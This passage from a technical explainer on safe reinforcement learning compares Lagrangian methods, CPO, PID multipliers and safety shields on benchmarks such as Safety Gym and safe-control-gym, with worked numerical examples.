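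The model has no damping, so it exaggerates how long the swings last, but they do occur in real training. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) reports oscillation, or overshoot that was slow to settle, in most of the Safety Gym environments tested with the ordinary Lagrangian method. In the paper's plots, λ trailed the cost by a quarter of a cycle, as it does in the table.

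### CPO, the rival

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, designed CPO to avoid this delay. Where a Lagrangian method carries λ over from one update to the next, CPO calculates a new weight on cost each time. One update goes as follows:

1. Run the current policy and estimate four things: the gradient g of the return (the direction in which changing the weights raises it fastest), the gradient b of the cost, the current excess c = J_c − d, and a matrix H that measures how strongly a change in the weights alters the policy's actions.
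2. Find the change in weights x that solves a simplified problem:

$$\max_x\; g^{\top}x \quad\text{subject to}\quad c+b^{\top}x\le 0,\qquad \tfrac12\,x^{\top}Hx\le\delta$$

The first constraint keeps the predicted cost within the limit, and the second keeps the new policy within a *trust region* of size δ around the old one.
3. If necessary, shrink the step until estimates from the collected data satisfy both constraints.
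4. If no step inside the trust region can bring the predicted cost within the limit, ignore the reward and take the step that lowers the cost fastest.

The prediction in step 2 treats the cost as a linear function of the weights, which is accurate only for small steps. The gradients come from a limited number of episodes, so they are noisy, and the algorithm also approximates the calculations with H. Any of these errors can put the new policy over the limit.

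Even an exact version of the trust-region update could exceed the cost limit. Achiam and colleagues proved that the excess is at most √(2δ)·γε/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount applied to each later step and ε is the largest change in expected future cost, in any state, from choosing one action by the new policy instead of the old. If γ is 0.99 and δ is 0.01, the bound is about 1,400ε. An ε of 0.1 would then allow an excess of 140, but discounted costs could total only 100 even if every step were unsafe, so the bound would rule nothing out.

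CPO nevertheless did well in its first tests. Achiam and colleagues trained a point robot, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone. They also trained the point and the ant to collect apples while avoiding bombs. They compared CPO with a method that used the same trust-region updates but a learned multiplier. CPO brought the cost almost directly to the limit, while the learned multiplier often over- or under-corrected.

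### The Safety Gym result

Ray and colleagues ran five algorithms on all 18 constrained environments: PPO and TRPO, which received no information about costs, Lagrangian versions of both, and CPO. They trained each algorithm three times per environment, with runs of 10 million steps for Point and Car and 100 million for Doggo. The averages below are relative to PPO, so a violation of 1 means the algorithm exceeded the cost limit by as much as PPO did.

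| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO-Lag | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lag | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

TRPO-Lag removed about 98% of PPO's excess cost, and CPO removed about 41%. Although CPO earned more than twice TRPO-Lag's return, the Lagrangian methods led because Safety Gym ranks policies that exceed the cost limit last. CPO might have led under a rule that traded return against cost.

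The result contradicted the 2017 experiments, and Joshua Achiam co-wrote both papers. Ray and colleagues blamed CPO's approximation errors and inferred that Safety Gym's tasks were harder than those previously used to test CPO. The Lagrangian methods also rely on approximations, but their multiplier, λ, adds up the violations the agent actually incurs. If the cost stays above the limit for any reason, λ keeps rising. CPO has no such running total, so the same prediction error can recur at every update. This explanation fits the results, though the experiment did not isolate it.

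The comparison also put CPO at somewhat of a disadvantage. Ray and colleagues left out a learned predictor of upcoming unsafe states, which the 2017 version could include to add a safety margin. They also tuned all the algorithms by hand and warned against reading the scores as the best each could achieve. But *GUARD* (2023), a later benchmark, found a similar pattern. Lagrangian methods were the most effective at safety, while methods based on CPO kept returns close to those of unconstrained training but were less safe, especially on robots with many joints.

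The averages also hide large differences between robots:

| Robot | PPO-Lag: return, violation | TRPO-Lag: return, violation | CPO: return, violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 0.348, 0.054 | 0.565, 0.014 | 1.005, 0.353 |
| Car | 0.373, 0.004 | 0.374, 0.022 | 0.794, 0.361 |
| Doggo | 0.0, 0.021 | 0.054, 0.019 | 0.552, 1.065 |

On Doggo, PPO-Lag's return was 0.0. Its low violation there doesn't show that it walked safely, since a robot that gets nowhere near its goals meets few hazards. TRPO-Lag did barely better, and CPO's excess cost was larger than that of PPO, which had no constraint. Unconstrained algorithms learned to walk and reach goals with Doggo, and Lagrangian methods learned to avoid hazards with Point, but no algorithm learned to walk and avoid hazards together. Crowded environments caused similar trouble. On level 2, TRPO-Lag's return was only 15% of PPO's.

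### The multiplier as a feedback controller

Stooke and colleagues treated the oscillation as a control engineering problem. A Lagrangian method adjusts λ by comparing the measured cost with the limit, much as a thermostat adjusts the heating by comparing the temperature with a target. The ordinary rule sums past errors, which makes it an *integral* controller, and integral controllers can oscillate when poorly tuned.

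The standard remedy is a PID controller, which adds a *proportional* and a *derivative* term to the integral one. After each round, the algorithm computes

$$\lambda=\max\big(0,\;K_P\,\Delta+K_I\,I+K_D\,\partial\big)$$

where K_P, K_I and K_D are settings called gains, and:

- Δ = J_c − d is the present violation. This proportional term raises λ as soon as the cost exceeds the limit and lowers it as soon as the cost drops below.
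- I is the running sum of Δ, which the algorithm never lets fall below zero. It removes violations that persist, and with K_P = K_D = 0 it gives the ordinary Lagrangian method.
- ∂ is the increase in cost since the last round, or zero if the cost fell. It raises λ while the cost is climbing, even if the cost is still under the limit.

In the toy model, keeping K_I at 0.01 and adding a proportional gain of 0.02 changes the costs from 75, 75, 55, 23, 0, 0 to 75, 35, 23, 21, 23, 24. The costs then settle at 25. The multiplier starts at 1.5 because the violation is large, and drops to 0.54 by the third round.

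Stooke and colleagues tested the method with PPO on Safety Gym. On DoggoGoal2, the proportional term gave combinations of high final return and low total violations during training that no setting of the ordinary method reached. On DoggoButton1, the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot. Raising the integral gain alone could also suppress the swings, but λ then jumped between extremes and the agent earned less reward. These Doggo results are not directly comparable with Safety Gym's baselines because the cost limits were looser, at 50 for DoggoGoal2 and 50 to 200 for DoggoButton1.

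Later evidence on PID control is mixed. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID and TRPO-Lag on its tasks, even after considerable tuning. Zhang and colleagues state that PID often fails to beat the ordinary update in practice. *LOCU* (2026) tested PID on a task with several constraints and found fairly stable costs only in a narrow range of settings. The theory is sounder than these results suggest. *SPPID* (2026) shows that the proportional term in effect adds an extra penalty to the Lagrangian, which steadies the search. But three gains are harder to choose than one, and good values for one task may not suit another.

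### The repairs of 2026

Three methods published in 2026 address different causes of the trouble.

**Disturbance rejection.** As the agent finds new ways to earn reward, its costs shift for reasons unrelated to λ. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* treats these shifts and noise as a disturbance. An *observer*, a small running calculation, estimates the disturbance from recent costs, and the algorithm adjusts λ to cancel it. The method also replaces the fixed limit with a target that starts at the agent's current cost and tightens smoothly towards d, which prevents an abrupt reaction to a large early violation.

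The tests were all in simulation and used four base algorithms in OmniSafe. With TRPO on CarPush, the share of training episodes over the limit was 55% for the ordinary multiplier, 45% for PID and 29% for the new method. With TD3, an algorithm that learns from stored experience, the share on RacecarGoal fell only from 75% to 71%. The moving target is a drawback for safe exploration because, by design, it allows violations early in training.

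A single multiplier λ puts the same weight on cost in every state. Zhang and colleagues argue that this makes an agent too cautious in open space and not cautious enough beside a hazard. A neural network can instead output a separate λ for each state, but earlier networks of this kind oscillated even more than a single multiplier. Raising λ near a hazard also raised it in safe places nearby, and later updates could erase penalties that were still needed.

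Zhang and colleagues added a penalty on the square of the violation, which takes effect immediately, while the multiplier is still adjusting. They also calculate a target value of λ for each sampled state and train the network to match it, whereas earlier methods only nudged the network's weights up or down. On eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five runs each, their method had the best overall balance of return and cost among the eight methods compared. The learned multipliers rose around each obstacle as the robot sped up, which makes physical sense because a faster robot needs more room to brake. The proof of convergence is less informative, because it assumes that return and cost depend on the policy in a simple bowl-shaped way and that the networks make no approximation errors.

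*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) changes the inner minimization of the Lagrangian problem so that its solution varies smoothly. Without the change, if λ is capped at some maximum, the exact solution for a fixed policy is zero below the limit and the maximum above it. The algorithm solves the changed problem again after each batch of episodes, using a simple numerical search that has no step size η to tune.

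Their penalty can also start before the average cost reaches the limit, d. It starts when c + m > d, where c is the batch's average cost and m is another average that gives more weight to episodes with high returns. If c is 15, m is 20 and d is 25, the sum exceeds the limit and λ becomes positive. High-return episodes count for more because further training is likely to make the policy behave more as it did in them.

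Yu and colleagues tested the method on five simulated robots with speed limits and on 18 settings of HASARD, a suite of tasks played from a first-person view. On the speed-limited Ant robot, the method exceeded the limit in 6.7% of training updates, compared with 38.7% for PPO-Lag, and its final reward was almost the same. Part of the gain could come from acting earlier, so they also tried a variant with a fixed early threshold. That variant exceeded the limit in 24.8% of updates, which suggests that adapting to the current episodes also matters. The method worked less well on Swimmer, where it still exceeded the limit in 27.1% of updates.

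### What an adjustable penalty cannot promise

A Lagrangian method with a single multiplier controls the average cost, so individual episodes can be far worse. *Saute RL* reports that during training on a Car task, TRPO-Lag's average cost was 16.65, but 10% of episodes had costs of at least 51 and 1% had costs of at least 64. Steadying the multiplier with PID control does not necessarily protect against the worst episodes. It lowered the average cost to 13.72, but the worst 1% of episodes had costs of at least 83.

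The method also doesn't guarantee safety before λ has settled. λ usually starts at zero, so the agent at first pursues reward without regard to safety. The mathematical guarantees apply to the policy that training eventually reaches. Stooke and colleagues note that the proofs rely on changing λ more slowly than the policy, which allows many unsafe policies during training.

Starting with a high multiplier is only a partial solution. Achiam and colleagues tried an initial value of 1,000 with the point robot, which kept the cost within the limit but could greatly reduce the return. They also argued that the protection would be temporary, because λ falls once the agent looks safe, and a newly learned skill can then raise the cost faster than λ can increase in response. For example, their ant robot, trained with a learned multiplier, stayed roughly within the limit for about 350 rounds of training,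 until it learned to run.

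## How do shields and safety filters work?

A Lagrangian method has to measure violations before it can respond to them. A *shield*, or *safety filter*, intervenes earlier, by checking each action before the agent carries it out. One time step goes as follows:

1. The agent observes the state and proposes an action.
2. The shield uses a model to predict where the action could lead, and checks whether the system would stay inside a *safe set* of states.
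3. If it would, the proposed action goes ahead. Otherwise, the shield substitutes a safe one.
4. The agent learns from what happened.

The safe set has to exclude both accidents and the states from which an accident can no longer be avoided. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) give the example of a car heading towards a cliff, which has to slow down long before the edge. Once it is too late to brake, the car is in an unsafe state, even though it is still on solid ground. Removing all such states leaves a *control invariant set*, in which every state has at least one action that keeps the system inside the set.

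### Masking, replacement and projection

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sort shields by how they handle unsafe actions. Suppose an action is a number between −1 and 1, only actions up to 0.25 are currently safe, and the agent favours 0.6.

- *Masking* removes the unsafe actions before the agent chooses, so it can only pick a number up to 0.25.
- *Replacement* discards 0.6 and executes a safe action that need not resemble it. This could be a random safe action, or a fixed emergency response such as full braking.
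- *Projection* executes the safe action closest to the proposed one, here 0.25.

These corrections also affect exploration. Projection moves every unsafe action to the edge of the safe range, so the agent tries edge actions disproportionately often. Krasowski and colleagues found in experiments that these edge actions often left few safe options at the next step, and that small numerical errors could leave the projection without a solution. Random replacement spreads the agent's attempts over the whole safe range.

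Masking is simple when the agent has only a few actions, because the shield can check them one by one. For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues had to propose their own version, which shrinks the full range of actions around its centre. In the example, it would limit the agent to actions between −0.25 and 0.25, which excludes most of the safe range.

### The logic-based shield

Alshiekh and colleagues build a shield from written rules. Their method has four steps:

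1. Write the safety rules in *temporal logic*, a formal language with terms such as "always" and "at the next step".
2. Write a coarse model of the environment with a finite number of states. It must allow for everything the real environment might do, but can leave out details that don't affect safety.
3. Combine the two into a game in which the environment tries to break a rule and the system tries to prevent this. Calculate the *winning region*, the states from which the system can avoid a violation forever.
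4. During learning, allow only actions that are sure to keep the game in the winning region.

One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. The outflow is between 0 and 1 litre per second. The inflow is between 1 and 2 litres per second when the valve is open, and zero when it is closed. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds.

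The shield for this tank forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. Three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres, so opening it at 94 could fill the tank. The shield also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres before the valve may open again. Both limits were computed rather than written into the rules. The computation solved a game with 602 states and took less than a second.

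Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shielded agent never breaks a rule if the real environment behaves as the model allows. This holds for any learning algorithm, even an untrained one. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if the action could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the model. But the computation needed to build such a shield can grow exponentially with the number of discrete states, according to Krasowski and colleagues, so the method suits small problems.

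### The learned safety layer

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, replace the hand-written model with one learned from data. They assume that the agent can measure a *safety signal*, such as a temperature or a distance to a wall, and that each signal has a limit C. Before reinforcement learning begins, a small neural network learns from logged data how each action changes the signal over one step:

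$$c(s')\approx c(s)+g(s)^{\top}a$$

Here c(s) is the present signal, c(s′) is the signal after action a, and the network's output g(s) measures how sensitive the signal is to the action. The *safety layer* then finds the action closest to the proposed one that keeps the predicted signal at or below C. Because the prediction is a linear function of the action, the answer is a short formula:

$$k=\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{c(s)+g(s)^{\top}a-C}{g(s)^{\top}g(s)}\right),\qquad a^{*}=a-k\,g(s)$$

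Suppose the predicted cost is 0.5 + 2a, the limit is 1, and the agent proposes a = 0.6. The predicted cost is then 1.7, which is 0.7 over the limit. Dividing this excess by 2² gives k = 0.175, so the layer changes the action to 0.6 − 0.175 × 2 = 0.25. Its predicted cost is 0.5 + 2 × 0.25 = 1, exactly the limit. If the agent had proposed 0.1, k would be zero and the action would pass unchanged.

k is a Lagrange multiplier, like λ in PPO-Lag. But the layer recalculates k for every action from a prediction, whereas λ accumulates violations from past episodes.

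The formula assumes that at most one constraint matters at a time, which is reasonable for a robot whose nearest obstacle is the only urgent one. It also accounts for only the next step, so it can miss dangers that build up through momentum. Dalal and colleagues compensate with a margin. In one task, a ball must stay between 0 and 1, and the layer starts correcting actions once the ball leaves the range from 0.1 to 0.9.

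The safety layer had no violations on four simulated tasks with ten runs each. Penalising the agent for approaching the boundaries, instead of using the layer, led to many violations. On two tasks with a spaceship, only the agent with the safety layer learned to reach the target, because the others kept hitting walls, which ended the episode.

The safety layer's clean record covers only evaluation episodes, not the training episodes in which the agent explores. The network learned from 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, which ended early if the agent broke a constraint. The safety layer therefore needs either harmless data from past operation or a period of unsafe exploration that the violation counts don't include.

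### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* h gives each state a number that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The filter lets h fall, but ever more slowly as the boundary approaches. If the state changes at the rate m(s) + b(s)a, the condition on the action a is

$$\nabla h(s)^{\top}\big(m(s)+b(s)\,a\big)\;\ge\;-\alpha\big(h(s)\big)$$

The left side is the rate at which h changes. On the right, α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, so h cannot fall any further once it reaches zero.

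For example, let h be a robot's distance from a wall in metres, let the action be its speed towards the wall in metres per second, and let α(h) = 0.5h. The condition then limits the speed to half the distance, so the robot can move at up to 1 metre per second when it is 2 metres from the wall, and up to 0.1 metres per second when it is 0.2 metres away. If the agent proposes 1.5 metres per second at 2 metres, projection reduces the speed to 1 metre per second.

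If the agent controls acceleration instead of speed, a valid h must include the stopping distance as well as the distance to the wall. A robot that is 2 metres from the wall, moves at 3 metres per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared needs 2.25 metres to stop, so it will hit the wall whatever it does. A valid h is therefore negative in this state.

Given h, the condition is linear in the action, so a computer can solve the projection quickly. Finding h is harder, especially among moving obstacles. The filter also needs equations of motion of the form above. If they are inexact, it needs a bound on the error, and a larger bound makes the robot more cautious.

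### Model predictive safety certification

Predictive certification replaces most of the work of finding h with planning during operation. Krasowski and colleagues describe a version with these steps:

1. Take the agent's proposed action as the start of a plan.
2. Search for further actions that keep every predicted state safe and end, within a fixed number of steps, in a *terminal set* where a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely.
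3. If such a plan exists, execute the proposed action.
4. If not, execute the closest first action for which a plan does exist.
5. If the search fails altogether, continue with the last valid plan.

For example, a robot might be 3 metres from a wall, moving towards it at 2 metres per second, and able to brake at 1 metre per second squared. The terminal set consists of the states where the robot is stationary. The agent proposes to keep its speed for another second, which would leave 1 metre to stop in. The robot needs 2 metres, so the filter rejects the action. The closest acceptable action is to slow down by about 0.44 metres per second over that second, after which full braking would stop the robot just before the wall.

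The guarantee comes from step 5. The system starts with a valid plan and replaces it only with another valid plan, so it always has a safe way to continue. A barrier function needs a formula for the whole safe set, whereas this method needs only a small terminal set, such as standing still, and finds the rest by planning. But it has to solve a harder problem at every step. Moving obstacles are also difficult, because a place that is safe to stop in now may not be safe later.

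### Learning the dynamics behind a shield

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a similar check but learns the dynamics during training. It models them with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives each prediction a margin of error, which is wide where data are scarce.

The shield predicts what would happen if the agent took its proposed action and a simple backup controller then ran for N steps. Each prediction is an ellipsoid that should contain the true state with high probability. If every ellipsoid lies inside the safe set and the last one lies inside a control invariant set, the agent may act. Otherwise, the backup controller takes over. The risks at each step add up, so a risk of 0.0001 per step limits the total risk over 1,000 steps to 10%.

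Goodall and Belardinelli compared the shield with CPO and PPO-Lag on ten control tasks, none of them from Safety Gym. By the end of training, the shielded agent had a measured safety probability of 1.000 on all ten. On one task with a badly placed obstacle, its return was 22.9. PPO-Lag had a return of 34.2 on that task but a safety probability of 0.000. CPO had a return of 15.3 and a safety probability of 0.939.

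The shield did not prevent violations early in training, when the learned model was still inaccurate. This is a serious weakness for safe exploration, since the shield's guarantee depends on an accurate model and the agent has to explore to learn one.

The method also requires some knowledge of the dynamics, because it needs a backup controller and its invariant set in advance. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Goodall and Belardinelli derived the controller from the simulator's own dynamics. The shield then intervened at every step, so the robot collected the full reward for staying healthy, but the backup controller chose all of its actions. A poor backup controller can thus keep an agent perfectly safe while preventing it from doing the task.

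The designs differ mainly in how much someone has to know before training starts:

| Design | Needed beforehand | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Logic-based shield | Formal rules and a coarse, finite model of the environment | No violations, if the real environment stays within the model |
| Safety layer | Measurable safety signals and logged data | None, though the tests found no violations |
| Control barrier function | Equations of motion, a valid h and a bound on errors | The system never leaves the safe set, if the equations and bound are right |
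| Predictive certification | A model for planning, and a terminal set with its controller | A safe plan always exists, if one exists at the start and the model is right |
| Gaussian-process recovery | A backup controller and its invariant set | A limit on the probability of a violation, once the learned model is accurate |

All the guarantees also require the shield to have access to the system's state. Krasowski and colleagues point out that a provably safe robot needs sensors whose errors stay within known bounds.

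### Why Safety Gym gives shields little credit

Safety Gym supplies almost none of the knowledge a shield needs. The agent receives lidar and motion readings, but not equations of motion, a safe set or a backup controller. A researcher could take the equations from the simulator's code, but comparing the shield with PPO-Lag would then be unfair because PPO-Lag lacks that information.

Even with the equations, calculating the safe set can be hard. Krasowski and colleagues say that one exact method, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis, is infeasible for systems with more than four state dimensions. Safety Gym's simplest robot, Point, has six: two for position, one for heading, and three for how fast these change.

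The scoring also gives a shield little credit for its main strength, preventing unsafe steps. Suppose a shielded policy has a return of 15 and no unsafe steps, while a Lagrangian policy has a return of 16 and 24 unsafe steps per episode. Both are within the limit of 25, so a table that ranks safe policies by return puts the Lagrangian policy first. Safety Gym's original rule would leave the two unranked if the shielded agent had the lower cost rate, but later benchmarks dropped cost rate from their main tables.

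A per-step constraint would reverse the order, and it would suit the irreversible accidents that shields are meant to prevent.

### Did shields beat Lagrangian methods?

Safety Gym's baselines did not include a shield, so the 2019 results don't show how shields rank. In *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) directly compared shields with other methods on a Safety Gym task where the Point robot must reach a goal without entering hazards. They built every method on the TD3 algorithm and trained each one five times.

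Two of the methods, Dalal and colleagues' safety layer and Recovery RL, were filters. Recovery RL trains a second policy to reduce risk and switches to it whenever the predicted future cost of the proposed action is too high. The filters were compared with an ordinary Lagrangian method and Feasible Actor-Critic, a Lagrangian method whose multiplier depends on the state.

| Method | Return | Unsafe steps, final policy | Unsafe steps, whole of training |
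|---|---|---|---|
| TD3, no constraint | 13.65 | 5.41% | 12.80% |
| Safety layer | 13.64 | 5.17% | 5.79% |
| Recovery RL | 12.24 | 4.06% | 6.40% |
| Lagrangian | 12.28 | 2.47% | 4.31% |
| Feasible Actor-Critic | 9.66 | 1.84% | 3.97% |

Both filters halved the share of unsafe steps during training, but the Lagrangian methods reduced it further. The safety layer's final policy was hardly safer than the unconstrained one. Safety Gym's usual limit is 25 per 1,000 steps, or 2.5%. Both Lagrangian methods met this limit and both filters missed it, although the experiment aimed for zero cost. The gap between the safety layer and the Lagrangian method is larger than the reported uncertainty. Recovery RL's result varied more between runs, so its disadvantage is less certain.

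Zhang and colleagues blame the safety layer's result on its linear predictions and the fact that it looks only one step ahead. They attribute Recovery RL's result mainly to errors in its risk estimates. These explanations apply to filters that learn from experience what is dangerous. Neither filter had a model of the robot, so the experiment does not show how a provable shield would have performed.

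The ranking of the methods also changed from task to task. On a simulated arm that pushes a cube past an obstacle, Recovery RL's final policy was unsafe in 0.66% of steps, against 6.28% for the ordinary Lagrangian method. On a four-legged robot with a speed limit, both filters were well above the safety limit, with 12.73% and 15.10% of steps unsafe, but the ordinary Lagrangian method was worse, at 27.17%.

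Combining the two approaches worked better on the speed-limit task. Zhang and colleagues trained a policy with a fixed penalty on predicted costs, then corrected each action in up to 20 small adjustments. The combined method was unsafe in 0.63% of steps, compared with 5.05% for the penalty alone and 38.87% for the correction alone. This suggests that a learned filter works best when the policy's proposed actions are already nearly safe.

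*Improving Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning using Unsupervised Action Planning* (2021) adds unsupervised learning of safe actions to PPO and compares the resulting method with Safety Gym's baseline algorithms. The method earned more reward than PPO-Lag on every task, and its safety mechanism reduced failures during learning on most of them. Like the safety layer, it learns which actions are safe but does not prove that they are.

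Krasowski and colleagues tested provable shields with five learning algorithms and ten runs of each. All the shields prevented violations throughout training, and replacement performed best on average. But the tasks were balancing a pendulum and steadying a quadrotor, and the comparison included no Lagrangian method. The claim that shields ranked well on Safety Gym has little support, because learned filters had mixed results against Lagrangian methods and these studies did not test a provable shield on a Safety Gym task.

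### Do agents come to depend on the shield?

A shield can keep an agent safe even if the agent never learns to avoid unsafe actions. Alshiekh and colleagues considered two ways to learn from a blocked action. The agent can receive either a penalty for it or the reward earned by the action the shield substituted. In the second case, the agent has no reason to stop proposing unsafe actions, since the shield always replaces them with safe ones. Even with a penalty, the final policy may still propose them, so Alshiekh and colleagues keep the shield on after training in both cases.

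Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) measured this dependence in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* by training 880 agents and testing them with the filter on and off. *Run time assurance* is an engineering term for a safety filter. In the docking tasks, a spacecraft starts 100 to 150 metres from another and must come within 20 metres of it at less than 0.2 metres per second. The filter enforces a speed limit that tightens as the distance shrinks.

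The table shows the share of successful trials for agents that trained with PPO and one type of filter, which switches to a backup controller when a simulation predicts trouble. Each row averages ten agents, with 100 trials per agent.

| Task | Penalty for interventions in training | Success, filter on | Success, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pendulum | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
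| Docking in 2D | No | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| Docking in 2D | Yes | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Docking in 3D | No | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Docking in 3D | Yes | 0.89 | 0.92 |

In 2D docking without a penalty, success fell from 92% with the filter to 34% without it. The penalty reduced the drop but did not eliminate it. In 3D docking with a penalty, the agents did just as well without the filter. Results also differed widely between agents with identical settings, so whether an agent comes to depend on the filter is partly due to chance.

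Hamilton and colleagues found that the best filters for training agents that don't depend on a filter were those that switched to a backup controller at the boundary of a precomputed safe set. They think this is because these filters intervene only at the last moment, which leaves the agent more room to explore. Barrier-type filters correct the agent earlier and more often.

Training without a filter and penalising violations was the most reliable way to produce an agent that was safe on its own. This is reasonable in a simulator, where violations are harmless, but it gives up safe exploration. When training itself had to be safe, the best option was a filter with a penalty for each intervention. Krasowski and colleagues also found that such a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions.

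Hamilton and colleagues also tried to replicate earlier studies of safe learning methods. They found that some had given the safe method easier starting positions or tuned only its settings. Almost all of the claimed improvement disappeared once they corrected for such differences.

Removing the filter can cause other problems too. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), agents also learn how long to wait between actions. With both the shield and its penalty disabled, they had to act more often on a pendulum, a cart-pole and a quadrotor, and they controlled the cart-pole and quadrotor less well.

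Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, trace part of the problem to how filters intervene. If a filter replaces every unsafe action with the same fallback, proposed actions of 0.6 and 0.9 have identical results. The agent cannot tell which was closer to being safe, so it gets little guidance on how to improve.

Their method, AutoSafe, blends the two actions instead of switching between them:

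$$\tilde a=(1-w)\,a+w\,a_{\text{safe}}$$

The weight w rises from 0 to 1 as the risk grows. When w is 0.5 and the fallback action is −1, AutoSafe changes a proposed action of 0.6 to −0.2 and a proposed action of 0.9 to −0.05. The agent's choice still affects the result, so it can learn from the difference. The blend also reduces random exploration near danger, because it multiplies the variance of the action by (1 − w)², which is a quarter in this example.

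In simulated tests, AutoSafe was as safe as standard filters and learned more smoothly. But the blend has a weaker theoretical basis than a hard switch, because an average of a safe and an unsafe action can itself be unsafe. Cao and colleagues approximate how the safety margin changes between the two actions, and choose the blending weight w to keep the probability of an unsafe action low. Their design still allows a hard override.

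## What did safe-control-gym measure that Safety Gym did not?

*safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) measures how much data a method needs and how well the finished controller works on a robot that differs from the one it was designed for. Safety Gym's scores leave out both. The benchmark also supplies the robots' equations of motion, which Safety Gym does not. The group, at the University of Toronto, wanted control engineers and reinforcement learning researchers to test their methods on the same simulated robots.

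*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021), a review from the same group, describes how the two fields differ. Control engineers traditionally start from a known model of the robot and prove that their controller works under stated conditions. Reinforcement learning researchers start from data, and their methods adapt more easily to new situations but lack such proofs. Research on safe reinforcement learning had grown from tens of papers to more than a thousand in a few years, but the group found few open-source simulations or controllers for comparing the results.

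### Three simple robots and two tasks

The suite simulates three systems:

- The *cart-pole* is a cart on a straight track with a pole hinged to it. The controller pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole upright. To travel right without dropping the pole, the cart first has to move left.
- The *1D quadrotor* is a drone with four rotors that moves only up and down. The controller sets the total thrust.
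- The *2D quadrotor* moves up, down and sideways in a vertical plane, and can tilt. The controller sets two thrusts, T₁ and T₂, one for each side.

The equations for the 2D quadrotor are

$$\ddot x=\frac{(T_1+T_2)\sin\theta}{m},\qquad \ddot z=\frac{(T_1+T_2)\cos\theta}{m}-g,\qquad \ddot\theta=\frac{(T_2-T_1)\,d}{I}$$

where x is the sideways position, z the height, θ the tilt, m the mass, g the acceleration due to gravity, d the lever arm of the rotors and I the drone's resistance to rotation. The drone has to tilt to move sideways, and tilting reduces its lift. At a tilt of 30 degrees it needs about 15% more thrust to hold its height.

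These three systems are much simpler than a Safety Gym robot among hazards. Yuan and colleagues wanted problems hard enough to expose a controller's faults but simple enough for people to understand the comparison. All three are unstable, so a controller that does nothing fails.

In the *stabilisation* task, the controller holds the system at a fixed state. In *trajectory tracking*, it follows a target that moves along a circle, a wave, a figure of eight or a square. The suite can score both tasks by adding the squared distance from the target to the squared control effort, with adjustable weights. Control engineers call this sum a cost, although it measures task performance, not safety. A reinforcement learning agent can receive the negative of this sum as its reward.

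### What the suite adds to Gym

OpenAI's Gym is the standard interface between a reinforcement learning agent and its environment. Safe-control-gym keeps this interface, so existing algorithms can run on it, and adds three features.

The safe-control-gym benchmark supplies *symbolic dynamics*, the equations of motion written as formulas that software can differentiate. The controller receives them at the start of each episode. A predictive controller can plan with them directly, though PPO can ignore them. The researcher can also supply equations with the wrong mass or length to test how a controller performs with an imperfect model.

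The safe-control-gym suite also defines its constraints as formulas and evaluates them at every step. They can limit the robot's state, such as its height, or the controller's commands, such as thrust. Safety Gym's constraints cover only the state.

Finally, researchers can add *disturbances*. They can vary the robot's starting state, masses and lengths, add noise or sudden jolts to the commands or measurements, or apply an outside force such as wind. A configuration file records the settings so others can repeat the test. Safety Gym has no comparable tests for a changed robot or faulty sensors.

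### A height limit and a height budget

A constraint in safe-control-gym has the form

$$c(x_i,u_i)\le 0\quad\text{for every step } i$$

where x is the state and u is the command. If a drone must stay at least 0.5 metres above the ground, then c is 0.5 − z. A drone that dips to 0.49 metres for a single step has broken the constraint.

Safety Gym's usual budget would allow 25 such steps per episode. Suppose the controller acts 50 times a second and the drone loses all thrust while hovering at 0.5 metres. It hits the ground after about 0.32 seconds, or 16 steps. If the episode ends there, the drone has crashed but used nine fewer steps than the budget allows.

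Brunke and colleagues rank guaranteed per-step constraints as the strictest level of safety and chance constraints as the next. Safety Gym limits the expected total cost, and they place this kind of limit in the lowest level, which only encourages safety.

The suite only checks whether a controller complied with a strict constraint; it does not enforce the constraint. In their experiments, Yuan and colleagues also reported the fraction of time that a controller spent in violation. This is an average much like Safety Gym's, except that under a "never exceed" rule the only passing score is zero.

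### A predictive controller that learns its model's errors

The learning-based controller in the experiments was *GP-MPC*. It combines model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly plans a short way ahead, with a Gaussian process (GP), which gives each prediction a margin of error. It treats the robot's true motion as the sum of a known part and an unknown part:

$$x_{k+1}=\bar f(x_k,u_k)+\hat f(x_k,u_k)$$

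Here f̄ is the supplied model and f̂ is its error. The controller works as follows:

1. It compares the model's predictions with what the robot did, and fits the Gaussian process to the differences.
2. At each step, it uses the corrected model to plan a sequence of commands that keeps the robot close to its target.
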